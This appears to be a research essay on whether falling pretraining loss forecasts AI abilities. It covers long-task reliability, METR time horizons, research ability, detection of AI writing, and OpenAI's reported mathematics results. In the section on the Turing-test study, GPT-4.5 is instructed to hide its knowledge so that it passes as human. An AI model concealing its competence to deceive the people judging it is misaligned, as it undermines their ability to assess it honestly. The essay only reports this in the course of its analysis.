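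The next table applies this to the upper end of his window. It shows when a released OpenAI model would be as capable as a model with a loss of 0.70 and the post-training of November 2026. The three rates of decline are Cotra and Denain's estimate for the period since the break in early 2026, the average since GPT-3.5, and their estimate for the period before the break.

| Fall in loss per year | Target stays at 0.70 | Target rises by 0.020 a year | Target rises by 0.036 a year |
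|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 nats | April 2027 | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| 0.057 nats | December 2027 | September 2027 | July 2027 |
| 0.022 nats | August 2029 | April 2028 | December 2027 |

Ignoring post-training makes little difference if loss falls quickly, because post-training has little time to improve, but if loss falls slowly, the fixed target gives a date more than a year too late. These dates combine a rate from open models with losses from closed ones, and scores from two versions of the index, so they are useful mainly for judging the size of the error. The drift could easily be faster, because both estimates of what a nat is worth attribute gains to lower loss that post-training probably helped to produce, and because OpenAI gained 22 points in 11 months when it introduced reasoning.

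A fixed loss target can still give a late estimate of when an ability will arrive. If a model at a certain loss has shown the ability, later models at the same loss should usually match it, because developers can keep the old post-training methods and add better ones. Heavily overtrained models may be an exception.

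## Does per-token loss capture coherence and agency over long tasks?

In theory, a low enough pretraining loss guarantees that a model's long texts are as good as people's. No model is close to that loss, so only experiments can show whether loss captures ability at long tasks. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models became capable of much longer tasks while their loss hardly changed. The measurements for 2026 are too noisy to show whether that year's faster fall in loss further increased the length of tasks models could do.

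### What a low loss guarantees about a whole text

The KL divergence between two sources of whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, given the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens, this chain rule gives

KL(whole text) = T × reducible loss per token

A second result, Pinsker's inequality, turns this into a guarantee about any property of the text, such as whether a proof in it is valid. The probability of that property under the model differs from its probability under human authors by at most

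√(KL(whole text) / 2)

Suppose 90% of human papers are sound and the KL divergence for a whole paper is 0.02 nats. The bound is then 0.1, so at least 80% of the model's papers are sound.

For a 10,000-token paper, the Direct Approach's target is a reducible loss of 0.0088 nats per token, or 88 nats in total. This bounds the difference between two probabilities at 6.6, which is useless because they can't differ by more than 1. At this loss, a difference of at most ten percentage points is guaranteed only for a text of two tokens. Extending that guarantee to the whole paper would require a reducible loss of 0.000002 nats per token, 4,400 times lower than the target. Reaching that loss would take about 10^57 FLOP under the 2022 Chinchilla constants.

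A model with 88 nats of remaining loss could in principle write a sound paper less than once in 10^42 attempts, if nearly all of that loss concerned soundness. But the loss could just as well concern punctuation and word choice, in which case the papers would be as sound as human ones. The theory therefore allows almost any quality of paper at the target. Barnett and Besiroglu get a usable threshold only by assuming that a human judge picks up a fiftieth of the evidence, or 1.76 of the 88 nats.

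### When a model acts on its own output

Developers measure loss on human text, so the model predicts each token from text that a person wrote. When the model generates text, it also predicts from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses this gap in programs that learn to copy an expert's actions.

Suppose a learner imitating an expert makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert also reached. A mistake can put it in a situation the expert never reached, such as steering toward the edge of the road, where its training doesn't determine what it does. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong. Ross and Bagnell showed that the expected number of mistakes over T steps can then grow in proportion to εT² instead of εT. If ε is 1%, the learner in this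 worst case gets about 0.5 steps wrong in a 10-step task and about 37 wrong in a 100-step task.

If the learner can get back on course within a few steps, its total error grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed teaching this recovery by having an expert say what to do in situations the learner itself has reached. Reinforcement learning has a similar advantage, since the model trains on its own outputs.

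Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related argument about language models in talks from 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, an answer of n tokens is acceptable with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concluded that the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

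The formula assumes that the error rate is constant and that a model never repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that a model makes a mistake at 1% of steps, but has a 10% chance of noticing and correcting it at each later step. It will be on course about 91% of the time, however long the task is. Some mistakes are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one mistake in ten is permanent, the model has a 50% chance of having failed permanently after roughly 690 steps, compared with 69 if no mistake could be repaired.

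Pretraining loss is probably a poor measure of this ability to repair errors. Books and published code are mostly final versions with the errors removed, so a model can predict them well with little practice at noticing its own errors. Yet repair could matter a lot for long tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports a common view that an AI that can plan and correct errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. The length of tasks that models can do would then grow faster than exponentially.

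A perfect predictor can still go wrong when it acts. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) calls one such failure self-delusion. Suppose a model learns from the notes of doctors who prescribed antibiotics exactly when a scan showed an infection, which it did for half the patients. The notes don't include the scan results, so the best possible predictor writes "antibiotics" half the time. After writing it, the predictor assigns a 100% probability to the patient having an infection, because that was true of every patient prescribed antibiotics in the notes, but the correct probability is still 50%.

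This model's reducible loss is zero, so lowering the loss can't help. The chain-rule guarantee applies when the model produces the whole text, but here the model writes the prescription and the patient's body determines what happens next. Ortega and colleagues propose that the model treat its own actions as interventions, which carry no information about facts it couldn't see. An agent that can run a test and read the result is partly protected, because the result is evidence the agent didn't generate itself.

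A model's long outputs can also drift when it isn't interacting with anything outside the text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman et al., 2019) compares models' perplexity on human text with the unpredictability of their own long outputs. The two should match if a model has the right distribution. GPT-2's perplexity on human text was about 24, but as it wrote, its uncertainty rose to the equivalent of a perplexity of about 61, a difference of nearly one nat per token.

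The drift was large but did not show up in the loss on human text. However, Braverman and colleagues found that adjusting a single parameter could reduce the drift without increasing the loss. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about recent models.

### Failures of training and failures of measurement

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a simple planning task that models failed to learn through ordinary training. Several chains of nodes meet at a centre, like the arms of a star. The model is given the last node of one chain and a list of all the connections in random order, and has to write the path from the centre to that node.

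Only the first step is hard, because the model must look ahead to find which arm leads to the goal. After that, each node has a single onward connection. During training, the model always sees the correct earlier nodes, so it quickly learns to follow the connections and gets almost no useful signal about the first choice. On new graphs, the trained models picked an arm roughly at random. Models did learn the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the path backwards from the goal, where no step requires a choice.

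This failure does show up in the loss. With two arms and a path of five tokens, choosing the first step at random adds 0.69 nats of loss, or 0.14 nats per token on average, while a model that could plan would have a loss of zero. Training failed to remove this excess loss. In ordinary text, though, such choices are so rare that the weakness would barely affect the average loss.

Most tokens are easy to predict from the sentences just before them, and only a few depend on something thousands of tokens earlier. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang et al., 2024) measures perplexity on just those few. To find them, Fang and colleagues compared the probability a model assigned to each token given the whole document with the probability it assigned given only the nearby text. They then selected the tokens for which the distant text helped most.

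This selective perplexity had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on tests of long-context skill, whereas ordinary perplexity had almost none. Loss on selected tokens could therefore predict ability at long tasks better than loss on all tokens. But Fang's tests measure how well a model finds and uses information in long documents. An agent must also decide what to do, and its choices change what it reads next.

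### Small gains per step, large gains in length

Suppose every step of a task succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole. The probability of finishing n steps is p^n, which reaches one half at

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If each step also depends on one decisive token, and p is the probability of the right token, the loss on it is −ln(p).

| Success per step | Steps at even odds | Loss on the decisive token (nats) |
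|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.105 |
| 99% | 69 | 0.0101 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 0.0010 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 0.0001 |

The number of steps a model can complete is 0.69 divided by its loss on the decisive token, so halving that loss doubles the length of task it can do. This is a reason to take small falls in loss seriously. An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

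This is also one reason forecasters can't infer the feasible task length from average loss. If one token in a thousand is decisive, the same improvement lowers average loss by 0.000009 nats.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested the arithmetic. They gave the models both the facts and the plan, to measure execution separately from knowledge and planning. At each turn, a model had to look up the numbers assigned to words in a dictionary and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

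However, the success rate per step fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's record of previous turns, its accuracy on later turns dropped. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but training them to reason before answering largely did. GPT-5, with reasoning, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. Scale, which also lowers pretraining loss, let models complete longer tasks, but pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of the reasoning training that largely stopped errors from accumulating.

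Even the first steps of a task can get harder when the task is longer. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran four preregistered experiments that asked two open reasoning models for a certain number of steps and then for twice as many. Accuracy on the steps common to both versions was lower in the longer version every time. The largest single cause seems to have been the longer lists the model had to consult. If a model that can manage 69 steps became ten times as reliable on short tests, it might therefore manage fewer than 690 steps in practice.

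### Do agents have a half-life?

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating the time they took to the model's success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

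Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need, called a constant hazard rate. If h is the time horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon is then a half-life, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

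The model also predicts how far the horizon shrinks when a user needs more reliability. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. An AI system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise.

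If the model is right, tasks probably consist of many subtasks, and current agents recover poorly from failing any of them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly observed that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. People appear to do better. They completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would therefore give them a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

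Ord later changed his mind, concluding in 2026 that agents' hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on. Other researchers had fitted curves that allow the hazard to change during a task. In these curves, a shape parameter of 1 means the hazard is constant, and lower values mean it falls. According to Zhao, the fits gave a shape of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models.

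Zhao proves that a curve of success rate against task length can't show that an agent's hazard, its chance of failing per minute, falls during a task. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 100 minutes. The agent succeeds on 34% of one-hour tasks and 22% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard would give only 11% at two hours. The hazard seems to fall because the agent's successes on long tasks are mostly on the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao shows that the same curve could even come from tasks whose hazard rises.

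Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. METR usually runs a model six times on each task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, only 3% of tasks would give the same result six times. Success therefore depends heavily on the task, and much less on random slips than the half-life suggests.

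Another measure is how much shorter a task must be for an agent to have a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts, rather than on a single attempt. In Ord's model, it must be four times shorter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría that found a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. Within Zhao's framework, this suggests that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. But that reading requires the start of a long task to be as hard as a short task, and Zhao's experiments found otherwise, so we don't know whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they go.

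For forecasts based on loss, the repeated runs matter more than the shape of the hazard. If a model always fails a task, the task probably requires something the model can't do at all, and averaging over steps won't reveal what that is. If so, calculating task success from per-step reliability works mainly for tasks that the model sometimes completes and sometimes fails.

### Do time horizons follow the loss curve?

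Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimates as of November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, whereas they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

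If decisive tokens improved at the same rate as all others, the horizon would be inversely proportional to reducible loss. We can test this against OpenAI's loss record. The loss floor for its code is unknown, but it can't be above 0.732, the loss of the unreleased model from November 2026. Setting the floor at 0.732 gives the largest possible proportional fall in reducible loss. The horizons below are METR's estimates on its original set of tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the figure for o3.

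| Model | Loss | Largest possible fall in reducible loss since GPT-4o | Time horizon | Growth since GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | | about 9 minutes | |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 1.2-fold | 30 to 40 minutes | about 4-fold |
| o3 | 0.902 | 1.01-fold | 92 minutes | 10-fold |

Horizons grew far more than reducible loss can have fallen, so the simple rule is wrong for these models. Reasoning and reinforcement learning are the obvious explanation for o3's longer horizon. GPT-4.5 didn't reason at length before answering, yet its horizon was longer than GPT-4o's. This is some evidence that lower loss helps, though OpenAI may also have improved its post-training.

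Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a reason to discount GPT-4.5's gain. They re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of GPT-4.5's gain falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, while o3 went well beyond it.

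The timing is also evidence that reinforcement learning caused the earlier acceleration. In *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizon doubles about every 3.5 months for models released from 2024 onwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in 2024 and 2025. As nostalgebraist points out, Anthropic's capability scores began rising faster in late 2025 without a comparable change in its loss trend.

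The cause of the growth in horizons in 2026 is much less clear. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster around February. If lower loss were the main cause of longer horizons, OpenAI's horizons should have started to grow faster at about the same time. Techkoll reports that METR's broader capability index shows no such speedup, though changes in how well models use output tokens could be hiding one.

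Measured time horizons are too uncertain to settle whether per-token loss captures coherence and agency over long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is over 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the current doubling time. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it used before the November update, because too few of those tasks were long enough.

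As that set of tasks became too easy, the choice of method also mattered more. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had affected recent models more than older ones, which lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Estimates at 80% reliability aren't a separate check because they come from the same two-parameter curve as the usual horizon (METR, 2026).

METR's long-run time horizon trend is more certain than any one model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models equally doesn't alter the doubling time, but comparing the trend with the loss curve requires detecting a change of pace within months.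 The doubling time could also be biased if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

If reinforcement learning drove the growth in time horizons, horizons should be longest on tasks whose answers a program can check, because reinforcement learning works best on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

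Horizons also look much shorter on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. We would expect such a gap if models had trained mainly on checkable tasks. But it could also arise because METR's tasks are self-contained, while real projects depend on context that a new hire would also lack.

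*METR Time Horizons* includes a scenario in which doubling times return to seven months by the end of 2026. METR's figure of 3.6 months in November shows no sign of such a slowdown. Reinforcement learning may have continued to lengthen horizons at the same pace, or its contribution may have slowed while better base models made up the difference. Either would produce the same steady trend.

A developer could separate the two explanations by giving base models with different losses the same post-training and the same budget of output tokens, then measuring their horizons on tasks long enough for the best model. OpenAI and Anthropic have suitable base models, but neither has published such a comparison.

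## Would a near-perfect predictor of human text be able to do research?

A perfect predictor of human text would need much of what researchers know, but it would make discoveries only as often as people do, and it would have to guess the results of experiments. Near-perfect prediction is therefore not enough for research in general. It is also not necessary for research in mathematics, because OpenAI has used a model to solve open problems there, even though software can still tell such models' writing from people's.

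### Why prediction might require understanding

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known version of the argument in a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He imagined a complicated detective novel in which the detective names the culprit on the last page, and argued that a model that reliably predicts the name must have followed the clues. He described text as a projection of the world, and argued that a model that compresses text well enough has to represent the people and events behind it. As early evidence, he cited a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron came to track whether the review was positive or negative.

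The detective example is less convincing for a model that predicts text well but not near-perfectly. With five suspects, a reader who has understood nothing can give the culprit a probability of 20%. A reader who knows that the culprit in such novels is often the least suspicious character can do better without following the clues. Lower loss on the culprit's name could therefore come from reasoning about the plot or from knowing the genre.

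In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He was responding to the claim that a model trained on human text could never become smarter than the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. To predict the factors, a model has to factor the product, whereas the author only had to multiply. Predicting a paper's results section requires working out the outcome of an experiment that the scientists could just run. Predicting which mistake a person will make requires detailed knowledge of how they think, which the person doesn't need to make the mistake.

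Yudkowsky also claimed that working out exactly who is speaking is harder than being that person. Models have since become surprisingly good at identifying authors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews' text and authorship had never been public. With no web access and no list of candidates, the model named the reviewer for 55% of them. It also named at least one author of 46% of research preprints published after its training data ended.

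These results support the claim that models learn about the people who wrote the text, but the ability depends heavily on exposure to an author's work. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of the 91 stories by unknown authors, and only 20% of those by authors it rated as moderately familiar. The models had also been post-trained and could reason before answering, so the tests don't show how much of the ability comes from prediction alone.

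Some replies to Yudkowsky questioned his comparison between a model's task and a person's. One commenter pointed out that brains also predict what their senses will receive next, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky agreed, and explained that he meant only to refute the idea that imitation stops at human ability. His argument does refute it, because a model that already matches the people who wrote its training text can still lower its loss by becoming more capable. Whether training will produce such a model is a separate question, and another commenter saw no reason to expect current designs to get that good.

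A model can also predict text almost perfectly without any of the abilities in these examples. If failing to predict a page of prime factors adds 1,000 bits of loss once in every billion tokens, the model's average loss rises by only 0.0000007 nats per token. The Direct Approach's target for a 10,000-token paper allows 0.0088 nats per token of reducible loss, over 10,000 times as much, so a model could meet it without being able to factor anything.

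### What papers leave out

Published papers rarely record failed attempts. The 2023 essay *Process vs. Product* argues that language models therefore learn results without the process that produced them, since they see finished stories but not the editing, and working code but not the debugging. Similarly, schools teach long multiplication as a procedure, but a model mostly sees the answers. In ten attempts, GPT-4 never correctly multiplied 3,523 by 5,573.

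Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. If an author spent hours on a passage and the model has to predict each word in one pass, the model's task is harder than the author's, so a perfect predictor would have to be more capable than the author. The two arguments are compatible because Yudkowsky describes what zero reducible loss would require, while the essay describes what models are likely to learn instead when the full task is too hard for them.

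*Process vs. Product* considered several ways it might be wrong. One was that models might learn to talk themselves through a complex problem step by step, perhaps with the help of relevant training examples. The essay was fairly sceptical of this, and suggested that it would still require training on each kind of task. Reasoning models have since made the approach work for many problems, but they needed reinforcement learning, which partly supports the essay's claim that finished text isn't enough.

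Missing experiments are a harder problem than missing drafts. Suppose half the drugs in a certain kind of trial work, and a real trial is right 95% of the time. If a paper's introduction doesn't reveal whether the drug works, the best possible predictor gives each outcome a 50% probability. The papers it writes about new drugs will have convincing tables and confidence intervals, but their conclusions will be right only half the time. Its reducible loss is still zero, because the uncertainty about the outcome is part of the entropy of the text.

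A judge who only reads the model's papers could never tell them from real ones. But if the judge finds out whether a drug works, a single wrong result is enough for 90% confidence that the model wrote the paper, since a wrong result is ten times as likely from the model as from a real trial. Barnett and Besiroglu's formula leaves out what a judge would learn in a laboratory, because pretraining loss measures only the evidence inside the text.

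Barnett treated research as the writing of high-quality papers, reasoning that a good paper presumably results from a process that includes all the necessary steps. This assumption is reasonable for people, who usually can't write such a paper without doing the work. The drug example shows why it can fail for a model trained only on the papers. When a reader objected that most science requires looking at the world, Barnett agreed and said that models able to reason reliably over long texts might not have a large scientific impact immediately.

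If this reply is right, the Direct Approach still works as a forecast of reasoning, but we can no longer claim that reaching the target loss would be enough for research. A model connected to a laboratory could get around the problem by running the trial and reading the result. The problem mostly doesn't arise in mathematics, because a proof's validity depends only on what is written in it. We should therefore expect text prediction to lead to research sooner in mathematics than in medicine.

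### Discovering only as often as people do

A model that accurately predicts human text also reproduces human mistakes. Suppose that, of all the papers people might write claiming to settle a famous open problem, one in 1,000 is correct. A perfect predictor asked to write such a paper would produce a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. A model that wrote a correct proof 90% of the time, and otherwise matched human papers exactly, would be better at mathematics, but its loss would be about 2.3 nats per paper higher than the perfect predictor's.

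Sutskever answered in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a user could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight and ability would do. Even if no such person exists, the model might extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data. This could work if the model has learned what distinguishes better reasoning from worse. But a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model will extrapolate well, because developers measure loss on text by real people.

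Checking the answers is more reliable. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct and software can recognise a valid proof, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. A perfect predictor with a proof checker could therefore do productive mathematical research even though each attempt was no better than a person's. Without a checker, a user would have 3,000 plausible papers and no easy way to find the three or so that were right.

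Readers of Barnett's post also objected that an important discovery lies outside the distribution of past papers. Barnett replied that existing models already wrote original poetry. This shows that a model can produce new text, but not that it can discover an unknown truth, since a poem doesn't need a proof as a theorem does. One reader proposed a more direct test, which would give a model only the information available to Isaac Newton before he found his laws of motion and check whether it reached equivalent insights. Open mathematical problems provide a similar test and don't require removing later physics from the training data.

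### What a five-minute judge can certify

The Direct Approach assumes that indistinguishable work implies competence. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the closest experiment on conversation. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person. The 284 participants were psychology students and online workers. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play a shy 19-year-old interested in internet culture, and in 36% when it had only basic instructions.

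Both versions had the same base model, so the difference between them didn't come from pretraining loss. An exact imitation of a person would win half its games, so winning 73% of the time doesn't mean that the model was indistinguishable from people. Somebody who reversed every verdict would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly 73% of the time, which means that the judges had misleading ideas about how people write.

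The games were also short, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes, and the instructions told the model to keep most replies under five words. If a judge saw about 30 tokens from the model, the Direct Approach's formula gives a target of about 2.9 nats per token for 90% confidence and a slowdown of 50. Chinchilla's reducible loss is less than a tenth of that. The comparison is rough, because a judge who chooses the questions can get more evidence from each token than one who only reads. Jones and Bergen found that judges did best when they wrote something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did either.

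Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% included small talk. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when their reason was that a witness lacked knowledge an AI would have. The winning instructions accordingly told GPT-4.5 not to show extensive knowledge of the world, so it had to hide some of its competence to pass as human.

Jones and Bergen say the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence, and shows whether a system can stand in for a person without anybody noticing. Five minutes of chat can establish this for a conversation between strangers, but not whether the model would keep an argument consistent over 20 pages or notice an error in a proof, because the judge never sees it attempt either. This doesn't refute Barnett and Besiroglu, who had a trained expert and a much longer text in mind.

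### Experienced readers and detection software

The conclusions of studies of longer texts differ greatly depending on the judge. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked members of the public about news articles. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) tested 19 annotators on 16 datasets in nine languages. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, recruited five people who often used language models to write or edit. Desai and colleagues tested frontier models as judges.

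| Study | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loth and colleagues | 1,054 participants | Couldn't reliably tell AI from human text |
| *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* | 19 annotators | 87.6% accuracy on average |
| Russell and colleagues | Majority vote of five frequent users | 299 of 300 articles correct |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | Caught 97% of AI texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts |

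Participants in Loth et al.'s study were no better at detecting text from models of only 7 billion parameters than text from larger ones. Few people would consider such a small model as competent as a professional journalist, so passing as human to an ordinary reader is poor evidence of competence. Even experienced readers varied in accuracy. One of the five in Russell's study caught most of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when o1-pro was instructed to write more like a human. The other four readers kept the majority vote accurate.

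Many of the signs that a model wrote a text have little to do with the model's ability. The readers in Russell and colleagues' study relied most on words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", then on formulaic structure and vague, optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists repeat "says" where models use synonyms. A developer could remove all these habits without making the model any better at research.

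Post-training produces part of this style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave base and post-trained models the same human-written openings, and detectors flagged the post-trained models' continuations more often. So how easily readers recognise a chatbot is a poor guide to its base model's loss. But base models are recognisable too. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a statistical detector identified text from the base version of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, with 97.33% accuracy.

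Models' writing also differs from people's in its ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who wrote a text's words and who came up with its ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas 97% of the time. When people retold AI-invented stories in their own words, it recognised 98% of the stories as AI-invented, whereas Gemini 4 Argon recognised only 30%. These tests show that current models can be distinguished from people, but they don't show that the models' work is worse.

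### What OpenAI's mathematics release adds

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had posed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. They include solutions to 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

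One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a shrinking sliver of the region where zeros might lie. A second paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians settled the whole-number version of this question in 1970, but the version for fractions had remained open long after that.

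These results show that a system built on a language model can do more than restate past papers, though past papers supplied much of the material. The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, but it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with given properties. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples to conjectures, so the model did not succeed mainly by searching for them.

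The release is also strong evidence that a model can do research while still being distinguishable from people, a possibility Barnett and Besiroglu allowed for from the start. Desai and colleagues didn't test these 722 papers, but their judges caught 96% to 99% of fully AI-written documents in a sample that included academic writing and peer reviews. Even without software, a judge could tell from the volume of work, since no mathematician has ever released work on 372 open problems in a day.

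The Direct Approach's compute estimate therefore looks very loose as a bound for mathematics. OpenAI's release doesn't include the model's training compute. If training took 10^27 FLOP, the estimate of 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP for a 10,000-token paper was about a million times too high, or about 6,000 times too high with the refitted scaling constants. Better algorithms since 2022 account for some of the gap. The estimate was also meant to cover transformative research in general, and a model that can prove theorems may not be able to do other kinds of research.

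### Low loss or checkable answers?

Pachocki connects the first groundbreaking mathematics with a loss of about 0.76, but the results also depended on what OpenAI did after pretraining. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved the performance of reasoning models on hard problems with almost no change in loss. Sutskever said in 2023 that post-training adds no new knowledge to a model and only specifies how it should behave. That was a reasonable description of the methods behind ChatGPT, but it fits the later reasoning models less well because of these gains.

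Go shows how far reinforcement learning can take a program when a rule decides who has won. *Process vs. Product* recounts how DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on 30 million moves by expert players, until it predicted their next move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself and beat the world champion. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger still without training on any human games.

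Mathematics has a similar advantage, since software can check a formal proof. But a model that began with random strings of symbols would almost never produce a proof that could be rewarded, and nothing would direct it toward the questions that mathematicians care about. Pretraining teaches the model known methods, so some of its early attempts succeed. The most likely explanation of OpenAI's results is that pretraining to a low loss gave the model a broad knowledge of mathematics, and reinforcement learning taught it to use that knowledge over a long attempt. The release doesn't include enough information to estimate how much each contributed.

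What a model can do also depends on inference compute, which a forecast based only on loss doesn't take into account. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues give an average of about three hours of computing per result, which they estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000, though the zeta result came from a different procedure and probably took far more. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a success rate of 45%, compared with about 9% here. The earlier problems may have been easier, but OpenAI had also previously used swarms of as many as 10,000 agents.

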